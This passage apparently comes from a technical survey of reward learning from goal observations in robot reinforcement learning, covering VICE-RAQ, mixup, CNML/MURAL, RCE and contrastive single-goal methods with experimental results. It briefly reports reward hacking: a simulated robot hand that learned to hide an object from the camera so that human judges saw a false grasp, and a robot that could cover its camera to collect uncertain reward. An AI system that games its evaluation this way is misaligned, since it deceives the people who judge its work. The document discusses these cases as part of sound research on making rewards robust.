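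In VICE-RAQ, a question helps only if the answer is yes, which adds the image to the positives. A "no" changes nothing, because VICE already uses every visited observation as a negative. The new positives may be especially useful because they come from the robot's own camera during training, so the discriminator cannot separate positives from negatives by accidental differences between the user's photographs and the robot's images.

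Singh and colleagues first tested VICE-RAQ in simulation, with only 10 positive examples per task and five runs for each method. VICE-RAQ and VICE without questions both learned to push a mug onto a coaster in every run, while the fixed classifier and the true 0/1 success signal worked in only some runs. In a harder task, opening a cabinet door by 45 degrees, VICE-RAQ succeeded almost every time and VICE without questions in some runs, while the fixed classifier and the success signal failed in nearly all of them. Results were similar for picking up a tennis ball. These results add to the evidence that a retrained classifier can be easier to learn from than the success signal, although Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier with a technique called mixup, which may account for part of the effect.

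On a real robot arm, each method received 80 goal images per task. The next table includes RAQ, a version that starts with an ordinary classifier and retrains it only on the person's yes and no answers. The percentages are success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Steps | Time | Questions | Fixed classifier | RAQ | VICE | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug | 6,200 | 1.5 hours | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
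| Draping a cloth | 25,000 | 4 hours | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shelving a book | 19,000 | 3 hours | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

Only VICE-RAQ succeeded in every trial on all three tasks. Draping needed only one of the two remedies, but the other tasks needed both for reliable success. In the pushing task, adding at most 25 new positives to VICE raised its success from no trials to all of them. VICE's failure without them is surprising, because it solved the simulated version in every run with fewer positives. The simulated runs were much longer, with 25,000 steps between questions, so 6,200 steps may have been too few without the extra positives.

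Ten trials give only a rough estimate of a policy's success rate. A policy with a true success rate of 75% would still pass all ten about 6% of the time. The trials also don't measure how reliably training produces a good policy. In simulation, VICE and RAQ varied considerably from run to run, so their scores of 0% and 60% on the real robot could change if someone repeated the training. The gap between the fixed classifier and VICE-RAQ, at 0 against 10 successes on each of three tasks, is much less likely to be due to chance. The experiments show that the method works on a real robot, but they did not include the true success signal or a dense reward that tracks the objects, so they don't show how many steps either would have needed.

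Singh and colleagues consider about 50 questions per run a burden, though a small one compared with labelling tens of thousands of images. The answers can also be wrong if the image is misleading. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand from a single viewpoint and judged whether it was holding an object. The agent learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a successful grasp. A person who answers VICE-RAQ's questions from the robot's own camera could make the same mistake and add a false success to the positive examples. Looking at the table itself, or at a picture from a second camera, would avoid this.

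## Smoothing the classifier and representing its uncertainty

Retraining on the agent's failures corrects the classifier's errors, but the reward becomes flat again if the classifier learns to reject everything the agent does. Singh and colleagues compare the resulting hard decision boundary to a sparse reward. One remedy is to smooth the classifier so that its output changes gradually between failure and success. Another is to give intermediate scores to states for which the classifier has little training data, which encourages the agent to visit them.

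### Mixup

*Mixup* trains a classifier on blends of its examples. The program picks two observations, o₁ and o₂, with labels y₁ and y₂. It then draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

õ = λo₁ + (1 − λ)o₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Suppose o₁ is a goal image, o₂ shows the mug beside the coaster, and λ is 0.7. A pixel in the middle of the coaster has a brightness of 200 in the goal image, where a white mug covers it, and 60 in the other image. In the blend, its brightness is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 60 = 158, and the blend's label is 0.7. The blend looks like a double exposure, with a distinct mug on the coaster and a faint one beside it. The loss for this image is lowest when the classifier outputs 0.7, so a classifier that jumps straight from 0 to 1 no longer minimizes the loss.

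The setting α controls the strength of the blending. If α is 1, all values of λ are equally likely. If α is close to 0, λ is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and training is almost the same as without mixup. *mixup* (2017), the paper that introduced the technique, argues that it makes a network's output more linear between training examples and reduces unwanted oscillations outside them.

Suppose the input is a position in the straight corridor with the goal at 10, and the only negative example is position 0. A blend with λ = 0.3 is position 3 with the label 0.3, and the best output at any position s is s/10. The reward p now rises by 0.1 with every step toward the goal. With images, a blend is two pictures overlaid, not a picture of the mug halfway to the coaster, so it is less clear that the output will rise as the mug gets closer.

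Singh and colleagues tried their simulated tasks with and without mixup. Mixup helped greatly with opening the door and picking up the ball, but made results slightly worse for pushing the mug. Smoothing may therefore explain much of their retrained classifier's advantage over the true success signal on the first two tasks, but it cannot explain the classifier's advantage on the mug task.

### Limiting the slope

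*Spectral normalisation* limits how steep the classifier can be. It divides each of the network's weight matrices by the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch an input. If h is the classifier's log-odds, then in a network with ReLU units this guarantees that

|h(o₁) − h(o₂)| ≤ ‖o₁ − o₂‖

where the right-hand side is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. In the straight corridor, the log-odds can then change by at most 1 per position. With the boundary at 9.5 and a slope of 1, p is 0.011 at position 5, compared with 0.0001 at the earlier slope of 2.

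The limit can also create a slope where the classifier would otherwise be flat. The loss always falls a little when the classifier gives a failure a lower score, so a flexible network will lower the scores of failures as far as the limit allows. If all goal observations have the same score, the log-odds of a failure then equal that score minus the distance to the nearest goal observation. In this ideal case, spectral normalisation would turn the classifier into a straight-line distance reward, the same reward that kept the agent at the start of the bent corridor.

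The limit may be too loose to do this for images. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and moving the mug onto the coaster changes 300 of the 21,168 numbers in an 84 by 84 colour image by 0.5 each. The distance between the two images is about 8.7, so the log-odds can still change by that much, which is enough to raise p from 0.013 to 0.987.

Other common techniques affect the slope less directly:

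- *Weight decay* penalises large weights. In the straight corridor, the weight is the slope itself. Adding 0.01 times the squared slope raises the loss from 0.01 to 1.01 for a slope of 10, but only from 0.68 to 0.72 for a slope of 2, so the gentler slope is now better.
- *Early stopping* ends training before the classifier has become steep. Updating the discriminator rarely, or in small steps, has a similar effect.
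- *Image augmentation* crops or shifts the training images at random. The classifier then has to give similar scores to slightly shifted versions of a picture, which makes it harder to memorise individual goal images. A shift moves the mug and the coaster together, so it does not create examples of partial progress.
- *Label smoothing* replaces the labels 1 and 0 with values such as 0.9 and 0.1. *TAD* (2026), a method for training a robot policy to imitate another, uses it for its discriminator. This stops the log-odds from becoming extreme, but the best output is still the same for every failure, so it does not add a slope.

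*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared seven ways of regularising a discriminator, in a study that trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated walking and hand tasks. Spectral normalisation did best overall. Weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, were only slightly behind. None of the techniques helped much on the four easiest tasks. When the discriminator network itself was not restricted in this way, its best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's.

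These discriminators compared the agent with complete demonstrations, which include states on the way to the goal. Goal observations alone are easier to distinguish from the agent's states at the start, so smoothing may matter more than these results suggest. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) also reports that spectral normalisation seemed to make training more stable, but it did not test this rigorously.

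Smoothing a classifier is of little use if the engineer then reduces its output to 0 or 1. With the 0/1 reward that Johannsmeier and Narang used, a gradual rise in the output from 0.1 to 0.8 would have made no difference.

### MEDAL++

*Self-Improving Robots* describes MEDAL++, which combines several of these techniques on a real robot arm. The robot learns one policy that does the task and another that undoes it, and alternates between them every 200 steps, so a person has to reset the scene only about once an hour. The last 20 frames of each of 50 demonstrations serve as goal observations for a VICE classifier.

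The researchers smoothed the classifier with spectral normalisation, mixup, and random crops and shifts. They also updated it only once every 1,000 environment steps and gave it only the wrist camera's view, which they found smoothed it further. Each robot practised for 10 to 30 hours, or about 300,000 steps. The table compares its success rate over 50 trials with that of a policy trained only to copy the demonstrations.

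| Task | Copying demonstrations | MEDAL++ |
|---|---|---|
| Grasping a cube, familiar starting positions | 85% | 100% |
| Grasping a cube, new starting positions | 8% | 82% |
| Hanging a cloth on a hook | 26% | 62% |
| Covering a bowl with a cloth | 12% | 46% |
| Inserting a peg | 4% | 52% |

Practice helped. For example, the robot learned to try again after a failed grasp, which the copying policy did not do. But the demonstrations also guided the robot during practice, because training kept pulling the policy towards the demonstrated actions and replayed demonstrations more often than their share of the data. The robot therefore did not have to rely on the classifier alone to reach the goal.

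In simulation, the researchers replaced the classifier's reward with the true success signal and got only slightly better results. They found that the demonstrations mattered more with the learned reward, perhaps because it was noisier. They did not test the method without the smoothing techniques, so the results show that a smoothed classifier can work on a real robot but not how much the smoothing contributed.

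### When a smooth slope is wrong

All of these techniques smooth the output based on the distance between inputs, which doesn't account for walls. In the corridor with a bend, the goal is two squares above the start. Blending those two positions with λ = 0.5 gives a point inside the wall with a label of 0.5.

In the zigzag maze that Li and colleagues used, weight decay and early stopping produced misleading reward peaks. According to Robohub, a smoothed classifier gives a high reward just across the last wall from the goal, so the agent goes there and never explores further.

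A smoothed classifier doesn't distinguish between a place the agent has tried hundreds of times without success and one it has never visited. If it did, it could lower the reward for the first without lowering it for the second.

### Conditional normalised maximum likelihood

*Conditional normalised maximum likelihood*, or CNML, makes this distinction by testing how easily the classifier could accept either label for a state. To score a state s, the program does the following:

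1. It adds s to the training data as a success and refits the classifier. The refitted classifier gives s a probability p₁ of being a success.
2. It removes that example, adds s as a failure instead, and refits the classifier again. This classifier gives s a probability p₀ of being a failure.
3. It divides the first probability by the sum of the two, so the score is p₁/(p₁ + p₀).

The two probabilities come from different classifiers, so they need not add up to 1. If s is unlike anything in the training data, each refitted classifier can easily fit the label assigned to s. Both probabilities are then close to 1, and the score is close to 0.5. If the data contain many failures that look like s, the first classifier cannot classify s as a success without misclassifying them, so p₁ stays low.

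Dividing by the sum minimizes the worst-case loss relative to a "genie" that knows the correct label. *Deep pNML* (2019), which applies the method to neural networks, compares the method's prediction with the genie's. If the label is success, the genie's log-probability is log p₁ and the method's is log p₁ − log(p₁ + p₀), so the method loses log(p₁ + p₀). The loss is the same if the label is failure. Any other division of the probability would lose more for one of the labels.

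In the simplest case, the classifier stores a separate probability for every state, so data about one state do not affect any other. Suppose s appears G times among the goal observations and the agent has visited it N times. The best-fitting probability of success is the share of successes, which gives

p₁ = (G + 1)/(N + G + 1) and p₀ = (N + 1)/(N + G + 1)

and therefore a score of

(G + 1)/(N + G + 2)

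For a state that is not among the goal observations, the score is 1/(N + 2), where N is the number of visits. The score is 0.5 before the first visit, 0.1 after 8 visits and 0.01 after 98. An ordinary classifier of this type would output 0 after a single visit.

This is an *exploration bonus*, a reward for going where the agent has rarely been. Suppose the agent in the corridor with a bend has made 98 visits to each of positions 0 to 4 and has never gone further. The reward is 0.01 at each of those positions and 0.5 at position 5, so the agent has a reason to go through the gap. After eight visits to position 5, the reward there is down to 0.1, while position 6 still gives 0.5. With log p as the reward, the first four steps towards the gap all lowered the reward.

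The bonus doesn't indicate where the goal is. Every unvisited state scores 0.5, including those in a dead end, so the agent may have to search everywhere. The goal's score also falls as the agent visits it. With 10 goal observations at a single state, the score is 0.92 before the first visit but only 0.1 after 98 visits, which is lower than the score of an unvisited state. Li and colleagues train on equal numbers of positives and negatives, which prevents the agent's visits to the goal from outnumbering the goal observations.

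### Where the direction comes from

A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a goal observation also affects the scores of states that resemble it. The next table illustrates this with invented probabilities.

| State | p₁ | p₀ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles goal observations | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Unlike anything in the data | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Resembles many recorded failures | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |

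An unvisited state near the goal now scores higher than an unvisited state elsewhere, so the reward guides the agent toward the goal as well as encouraging exploration. As with mixup, this guidance is reliable only to the extent that states that look like the goal are actually close to it. If states on both sides of a wall look alike, the score will at first be high on both sides. Unlike with mixup, repeated visits to the wrong side should lower the score there.

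### MURAL

CNML is hard to use because every score requires two rounds of training. In *Amortized Conditional Normalized Maximum Likelihood*, Zhou and Levine (2020) call an exact calculation intractable for all but the simplest models, and propose an approximation based on how probable different network weights are given the data. In Li and colleagues' tests, refitting the network took 15 to 21 seconds per state. At that rate, 1,000 environment steps would take four to six hours. Robohub estimates that a full training run would take more than a month.

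MURAL, a method by Li and colleagues, uses meta-training to shorten this process, much as Xie and colleagues used it to learn a new goal from five examples. It makes two practice problems from each sampled data point, adding the point as a success in one and as a failure in the other. It then trains shared weights from which a single gradient step comes close to solving either problem. Scoring a new state requires two such steps, one for each label, and takes about 0.009 seconds. A thousand environment steps take 39 to 74 seconds with MURAL, compared with 20 to 48 for an ordinary classifier.

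The program gives more weight to training points close to the state it is scoring, so that one gradient step is enough. The weight falls to 0.1 at a distance that Li and colleagues tuned for each task. Resemblance between states therefore depends partly on the straight-line distance between their coordinates, which suits some tasks better than others.

MURAL was tested on seven simulated tasks, with 150 goal observations for each. Two were mazes, one zigzag and one spiral. In three others, a robot arm had to push a puck, open a door, or lift a ball to a point high above a table. In the last two, a four-legged robot had to walk through a maze and a robot hand had to move an object to a new position.

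The comparison methods included:

- VICE, which Li and colleagues tuned with and without mixup and weight decay
- VICE with a bonus for novelty, based on the true visit counts in the two simple mazes
- exploration methods that do not use goal observations
- a success-only reward
- a hand-written reward for straight-line distance to the goal

MURAL learned faster or reached a higher success rate than the earlier methods on all seven tasks, with five runs per method. It did about as well as the distance reward or better. The arm and hand tasks are a fairer test of this than the mazes, where straight-line distance leads into walls. The comparison with VICE with true visit counts is more informative, because that method added an exact exploration bonus to a classifier and still did not work as well.

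The reward plots suggest why. In the zigzag maze, MURAL's reward was close to the ideal count-based score where the agent had been, and it also sloped towards the goal. For the ball-lifting task, Li and colleagues plotted the reward at several heights above the table. MURAL's reward rose smoothly towards the goal position, even where the robot had never lifted the ball, while the ordinary classifier's reward had a sharp boundary. The slope points the right way here because nothing stands between the ball and the goal. However, the robot must first grip the ball, and a slope based on the ball's height gives no reward for that. The exploration bonus may help with this step.

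Li and colleagues also tested the two parts of the reward separately. First, they removed the goal observations from the CNML classifier, leaving only a novelty bonus, and added this bonus to an ordinary classifier's reward. The agent did poorly on the task they tested. Second, they divided the zigzag maze into a 16 by 16 grid and shuffled the coordinates, so that neighbouring squares no longer had similar coordinates and a classifier could not learn a useful direction. MURAL still solved the shuffled maze in most runs, presumably by systematic search, while VICE did much worse. MURAL did better in the original maze, so both the bonus and the direction contributed.

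All of these experiments were in simulation, and none of the classifiers received camera images. Their inputs ranged from two coordinates in the mazes to 15 numbers for the four-legged robot, and the hand's classifier received only the object's position. Distance between coordinates is often related to progress, but distance between images can depend mostly on the arm and its shadow. The method's success with coordinates is therefore limited evidence that it would work with camera images.

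Cho, Lee and Kim (2023), in *Outcome-directed Reinforcement Learning by Uncertainty & Temporal Distance-Aware Curriculum Goal Generation*, used CNML to choose intermediate goals for an agent to practise. Numerical errors in the approximation sometimes made states near the start or at the edge of the explored area look unfamiliar. They corrected for this with a learned estimate of how many steps separate a state from the start. They also had to add a preference for states that scored above 0.5, because uncertainty alone did not lead the agent to the final goal.

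### Rewarding or penalising uncertainty

Other methods measure uncertainty by training several models and comparing their outputs. *Diversify & Conquer* (2023) trains its goal classifiers to give different outputs for unseen states and uses those differences to find the edge of the explored area. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) learns rewards from people's comparisons of flights and adds a bonus where its reward models' outputs differ. The models tend to become alike during training, which would remove the bonus, so the method resets some of them from time to time.

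*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead lowers the value of actions whose reward is uncertain, to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the reward. These errors are most likely where the model has little data.

The right approach depends largely on whether the goal classifier keeps learning. If a robot covers its camera and the image is unlike any in the training data, CNML scores the image at about 0.5. Retraining adds the covered view to the negatives, so its score falls with each visit. If the classifier were fixed, the score would stay at 0.5 and the robot could collect it as reward indefinitely, so a penalty for uncertainty is safer. A penalty may also be better when a single visit can do damage, as when a robot presses a memory module into the wrong slot.

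Neither a bonus nor a penalty identifies which unfamiliar states lead to the goal, but the agent's own successes can, once it has some. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) trains a discriminator to separate successful episodes from unsuccessful ones, rather than finished states from unfinished ones. A state on the way round a wall can then score highly even if it looks nothing like the goal, because successful episodes pass through it. On simulated and real robot tasks, policies with some prior training improved much faster with this reward than with the success signal alone.

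## Predicting future success instead of present success

A goal classifier estimates whether the task is finished now, and the correct answer is no at every step before the goal. A different model could estimate the probability that the agent will finish the task later if it continues from its current state. That probability changes along the whole route, because an agent two steps from the goal is more likely to get there soon than one ten steps away.

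Suppose the agent in the corridor with a bend walks directly to the goal and stays there, and each step of delay multiplies the prediction by a discount factor of 0.9. The prediction is then 0.35 at position 0, 0.53 at position 4 and 0.81 at position 8. The smooth goal classifier gave positions 0 and 8 the same reward and position 4 a lower one.

A model of this kind is a value function, so the agent can choose the action with the highest predicted success, and the engineer doesn't need a separate reward. Training uses the same goal observations as before, plus the agent's own transitions, which record what state followed each action. Edwards and Isbell also learn values, but from videos of experts.

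### Telling future states from random ones

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020), in *C-Learning*, train a classifier on pairs. One half of each pair is a state s and the action a that the agent took there. The other half is a second state, s₊, and the classifier estimates whether s₊ came later in the same attempt or is a random state from the data. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a stored state and action.
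2. Draw a random number of steps, with nearer times more likely, and take the state that followed after that many steps. This is the positive.
3. Take a random state from all the stored attempts. This is the negative.
4. Adjust the classifier to tell the two apart.

No step requires a success, because every attempt has a future, even a failed one. By the same argument as for the goal classifier, the best output is

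C(s, a, s₊) = p(s₊|s, a) / (p(s₊|s, a) + p(s₊))

where p(s₊|s, a) is how likely s₊ is to follow, with later times discounted, and p(s₊) is how common it is overall. Rearranging this (an application of Bayes' rule) gives

p(s₊|s, a) = p(s₊) · C / (1 − C)

To pursue a goal g, the agent substitutes g for s₊ and compares actions. If C is 0.8 for one action and 0.5 for another, the odds C/(1 − C) are 4 and 1, so the goal is four times as likely to follow the first action. The factor p(g) is the same for every action, so the agent can compare them without estimating it.

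C-learning also avoids a difficulty with sparse rewards. If positions are continuous and there is any randomness, the chance of reaching one exact position is zero. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a reward of 1 for reaching exactly the goal g therefore has a true value of zero everywhere. Engineers usually add a tolerance, which requires a way to measure distance. C-learning instead estimates a probability density, which can be above zero at a single point.

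The recorded futures come from an older policy, but the agent needs predictions for its current one. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore split the future into the next state, which the data contain, and everything after it. For the later part, they use the classifier's prediction at the next state, with an action from the current policy. In simulated robot tasks, their method, C-learning, estimated future states more accurately than earlier methods and reached goals about as well.

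Dynamical distance learning, which Hartikainen and colleagues proposed in 2020, predicts the number of steps between two states instead of a probability. The negative of that number can serve as a dense reward. In the corridor with a bend, this reward would be −10 at the start and −2 at position 8, regardless of straight-line distance. But the agent can count steps only between states it has reached, so its estimate for a goal it has never reached is an extrapolation.

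### Success examples in place of a reward

C-learning takes one goal state at a time. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* extends the idea to a set of success examples, such as pictures of a book in different slots. The method is called *recursive classification of examples*, or RCE. Its classifier C(s, a) estimates whether action a in state s leads to any success later on. The loss is

L = −(1 − γ) · avg[log C(s*, a)] − avg[γw log C(s, a) + log(1 − C(s, a))]

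The first average is over success examples s*, with actions from the current policy, and the second is over the agent's stored transitions. The number w is the classifier's odds at the next state s′:

w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′))

Without the term containing w, this would be the loss of an ordinary goal classifier. The added term raises the target for a state if the next state looks promising. Minimising the loss for each state separately gives the update

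odds(s, a) ← (1 − γ) · p(success now | s) + γw

This has the same form as the standard value function update, with (1 − γ) · p(success now | s) in place of the reward. The program never computes that quantity, because the success examples supply it through the first term of the loss.

For example, suppose an agent always moves forward through three states, Start, Middle and Goal, and then stays at Goal. Only Goal counts as success, γ is 0.9, and all odds start at 0. The first update raises the odds at Goal to 0.1. In the second update, Middle has w = 0.1, so its new odds are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which corresponds to an output of 0.083. A goal classifier's target for Middle would stay at 0.

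| Odds of future success | Start | Middle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 update | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| After 2 updates | 0 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| After 3 updates | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| After many updates | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

(The real loss leaves out how often the task is finished overall. That multiplies all the odds by the same constant and doesn't change which action is best.)

RCE still depends on how the user collected the examples. Its implied reward at a state is proportional to g(s)/q(s), which is how common the state is among the success examples divided by how common it is in the agent's data. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* justifies this by assuming that the user visited each state about as often as the agent does. That assumption fails if a person tidies things onto a shelf at eye level but the robot mostly works near the floor. In a small navigation test with two groups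 of success states, an agent trained on a fixed set of transitions went only to the nearer group. When it kept collecting new data, it visited both, probably because the ratio falls wherever the agent goes often.

### RCE against VICE and imitation methods

The main experiments used seven simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 success examples for each and no rewards or demonstrations. The comparison methods, which received the same examples, included VICE, Kostrikov and colleagues' discriminator method, Xu and Denil's method for unlabelled successes, and SQIL, an imitation method that gives a reward of 1 to the examples and 0 to everything else.

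RCE had the highest return on all seven tasks. No other method made any progress on two of them, picking an object out of a bin and using a robot hand to pick up a hammer and knock a nail into a board. SQIL was the closest competitor, but it made progress only on the two easiest tasks.

The hammer task shows why predicting future success can help. An image of the hand holding the hammer, with the nail still sticking out, is a negative for a goal classifier. Once the agent has driven the nail in from there, RCE can give that state a high value. But the published curves plot total return, so they don't show how long the agent searched before its first success or how much faster it learned afterwards.

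All methods solved a very simple reaching task, which makes it less likely that the comparison methods were implemented incorrectly. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* attributes the advantage to learning values directly, without a separate reward model. SQIL also has no reward model, and it learned faster than the remaining methods on the image tasks. That fits the explanation, but the methods also differ in other ways.

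With camera images, RCE learned to reach for objects of varying position and size and to clear an object off a table. The other methods learned the reaching tasks more slowly and made no progress on clearing. Every method, including RCE, struggled on image versions of the harder manipulation tasks. The classifier's outputs were poorly calibrated, so they can be used to rank actions, but an output of 0.8 can't be read as an 80% chance of success. RCE also failed when the researchers gave it complete demonstrations as examples, because it treats every example as a finished task, including frames from the start of a demonstration.

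### Before the first success

In the three-state chain, the agent had already reached Goal. Suppose instead that it has only moved back and forth between Start and Middle. The update then sets each state's odds to 0.9 times the other's, so both must be zero. A classifier that stores a separate output for each state therefore gives no more guidance than a 0/1 reward until the agent first succeeds.

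Once the agent has found a success, predicting future success spreads that information to earlier states faster, though it does not shorten the search itself. RCE learned much better when it used targets from several steps ahead, which pass information back faster than the one state per update in the table. The version of C-learning that uses recorded futures is faster still, because one successful attempt supplies positive pairs for every state along the way.

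A neural network's output can increase toward the goal before the first success, because raising it for the success examples also raises it for states that look similar. In the corridor with a bend, the output would again be high at the start, which is close to the goal in a straight line. A fixed goal classifier would keep giving the same reward there, but the recursive update lowers the odds if the agent stays at the start and no success follows. Each update multiplies them by 0.9, which reduces them to 0.5% of their initial value after 50 updates. Training on the success examples again may partly reverse this decrease each time.

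### One goal and no reward

Contrary to these arguments and their own expectations, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found in *A Single Goal is All You Need* that an agent with a single goal observation did not have trouble finding its first success.

Their agent receives one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the left-hand bin. It gets no reward, not even for success, and no demonstrations or easier goals. It learns by *contrastive reinforcement learning*, a relative of C-learning that compares the true future state with many random ones at once. One network turns a state and action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list ψ(s₊). The score f(s, a, s₊) is their dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. For N candidate states, the main part of the loss is

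−log( exp f(s, a, true future) / Σ exp f(s, a, candidate) )

which is small if the true future has a much higher score than the others. With perfect training, the score is the logarithm of p(s₊|s, a)/p(s₊), the same ratio that C-learning estimates.

Liu and colleagues always send the agent towards the one hard goal to collect data, whereas earlier versions sent it towards a range of goals. When they update the policy, they still train it on many stored states as goals. Training the policy on the hard goal alone made results worse.

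They tested the method on four simulated tasks, with five runs each. In three of the tasks, a robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a point had to travel through a spiral maze. The table compares the average number of attempts the agent needed for its first success with the results of random actions. The step counts assume that training attempts were as long as those in the random test.

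| Task | Successes with random actions | Attempts to first success | Approximate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on box | 0 in 600,000 attempts | 3,197 | 400,000 |
| Block between bins | 0 in 600,000 attempts | 9,329 | 1.2 million |
| Peg in hole | 0 in 600,000 attempts | 15,895 | 2.0 million |
| Spiral maze | 0 in 400,000 attempts | 11,724 | 1.2 million |

Before its first success, the arm learned to move its gripper, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. It also tried things with no obvious use, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Different runs produced different solutions. One policy pushed the block against the wall of the bin and flicked it across, while another picked it up and set it down gently.

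Liu and colleagues also trained the same algorithm with easy, medium and hard goals that a person had chosen, with one drawn at random for each attempt. Using only the single hard goal led to considerably higher success on all four tasks. The comparison is well controlled because only the goals used for collecting data changed.

The comparison with dense rewards is less conclusive. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm behind VICE-RAQ, rarely reached the goal with either a sparse or a dense reward. But this comparison changed the learning algorithm as well as the reward. In the spiral maze, the dense reward was the distance to the goal, which can mislead an agent in a maze. On the arm tasks, it was a reward written for each task, and Liu and colleagues note that earlier methods had solved these tasks with dense rewards. The agent's dense reward did rise during training, so it was learning something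 even though it rarely reached the goal.

These experiments are the strongest evidence against Edwards and Isbell's expectation that learning from goal observations alone is slow. With a single goal observation, the agents found successes that random search never found. Learning would still take a long time on a real robot. At the pace of the mug task, 400,000 steps would take about four days and two million about 20 days, just to reach the first success. The agents also appear to have received positions rather than camera images, and the experiments did not include a goal-classifier reward.

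### Why the agent explores

Liu and colleagues wrote that they did not have a clear explanation, but they found that the two separate networks matter. The method no longer worked well when a single network took the state, action and goal together and output the score.

A later paper with two of the same authors offers an explanation. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, show that the agent behaves as if it received a reward of

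r(s) = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

This is the similarity between the network's description of the current state and its description of the goal. The proof assumes that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average description of the states that follow, an assumption that holds only approximately.

At the start of training, the network maps all states to nearly the same vector, so every state looks like the goal. Training then has to separate states from different attempts. Suppose each state's vector has length 1 and is the sum of a component of size c along the goal's vector and a component unique to that state, which is orthogonal to the goal's vector and to every other state's unique component. If c is 0.9, two unrelated states have a dot product of 0.81. Lowering c to 0.1 reduces this to 0.01, which makes the states much easier to tell apart, but it also lowers each state's similarity to the goal from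 0.9 to 0.1. The training data contains only states the agent has visited, so their reward falls while the reward for unvisited states stays high.

When the agent first reaches the goal, the goal becomes a true future state for every state on the route. Those states become more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to repeat the route. Bastankhah and colleagues prove under simplified conditions that similarity to the goal falls before success. They observed the rise in similarity after success in experiments but did not prove it.

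They also tested the explanation by changing the descriptions directly. In a maze with four rooms, they gave one patch of floor the same description as the goal. The agent visited the patch far more often, and frequently detoured through it even on successful attempts. When they gave a whole room the opposite description, the agent avoided it and found another route. In a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, the most visited states were the least similar to the goal before the first success and the most similar afterwards.

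The early predictions are therefore useful even though they are inaccurate. They give no information about where the goal is, but they are too high for states the agent hasn't tried, and they fall when it tries them. CNML's scores for unfamiliar states and a step penalty in Q-learning have a similar effect, and Bastankhah and colleagues compare the effect to R-MAX.

The effect does not require neural networks. A version that stored a list of 16 numbers for each state explored well, while one that stored a single similarity score for each pair of states needed about 100 times as many samples. Sharing information between states seems to make the search efficient, and a network shares even more, because ruling out one state also lowers the similarity of its neighbours.

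This sharing can also keep the agent away from irrelevant states. Bastankhah and colleagues added a number that changed at random whenever the agent was in one of the four rooms. The single-goal agent visited 36% of the enlarged set of states, while an agent with a novelty bonus visited 91%. Without the random number, the single-goal agent covered slightly more of the maze than the agent with the novelty bonus (90% against 82%). The same tendency could hurt the agent if the only route to the goal passes through states that look unlike the goal, as its avoidance of the altered room suggests.

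*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) produces the effect deliberately by using similar contrastive descriptions to compute an explicit exploration reward. It reports broad coverage in mazes, manipulation tasks and an open-world game.

### Extensions and failures

In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) applied the single-goal method to teams of agents in battles in the video game StarCraft. They compared it with two standard methods that received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. In one of five scenarios, the single-goal method's win rate was about three times that of the better standard method. In the other four, only the single-goal method won any battles.

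Nimonkar and colleagues defined the goal in these battles as a total enemy health of zero and trained the agents using the health totals that the team reached. A team that has lowered the total from 100 to 60 has learned something about lowering it further, so this goal includes a measure of progress that a photograph of a finished task would not. The researchers report that the method was not very sensitive to this choice, though different ways of writing the goal can change how the agents learn. Their paper and the explanation by Bastankhah and colleagues both share authors with the original study, so results from other groups would be valuable.

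Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), however, argue for intermediate goals. In *DISCOVER*, the agent chooses its next goal from states it has already reached, preferring those that it can probably reach again, that it is still unsure about, and that seem to lead towards the final target. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the number of attempts before the target comes within reach grows with its distance from the start and not with the size of the whole space. One assumption is that the agent can generalise from the goals it has practised to the target, and they warn that without this it may never get there. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method that proposes its own intermediate goals, and it rarely reached the target except in the spiral maze. But that method used a different learning algorithm and chose its goals differently, so the result does not settle whether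 goals chosen as in *DISCOVER* would help.

Contrastive learning can also misjudge actions that end an attempt early. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Arrive and Survive*, studied robots whose attempts stop when they fall or enter a hazard. Suppose a robot reaches the goal and falls 10 steps later, while another reaches it and stays upright for 500 steps. The standard method draws a future state from each recording and gives both the same weight, although the robot that fell had almost no future. With a discount factor of γ and L steps left before the failure, the share of the discounted future that remains is

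Z = 1 − γᴸ

For γ = 0.99, this is about 0.10 for the robot that fell and 0.99 for the one that stayed upright. Early in training, most attempts are short, so the method can keep reinforcing behaviour that ends in a fall. The researchers' correction multiplies each recording's loss by Z and adds the logarithm of a predicted Z to each action's score. On nine of 12 simulated tasks, the corrected method kept robots at the goal for much longer than the standard method did, and on the other three it kept them there for at least about as long.

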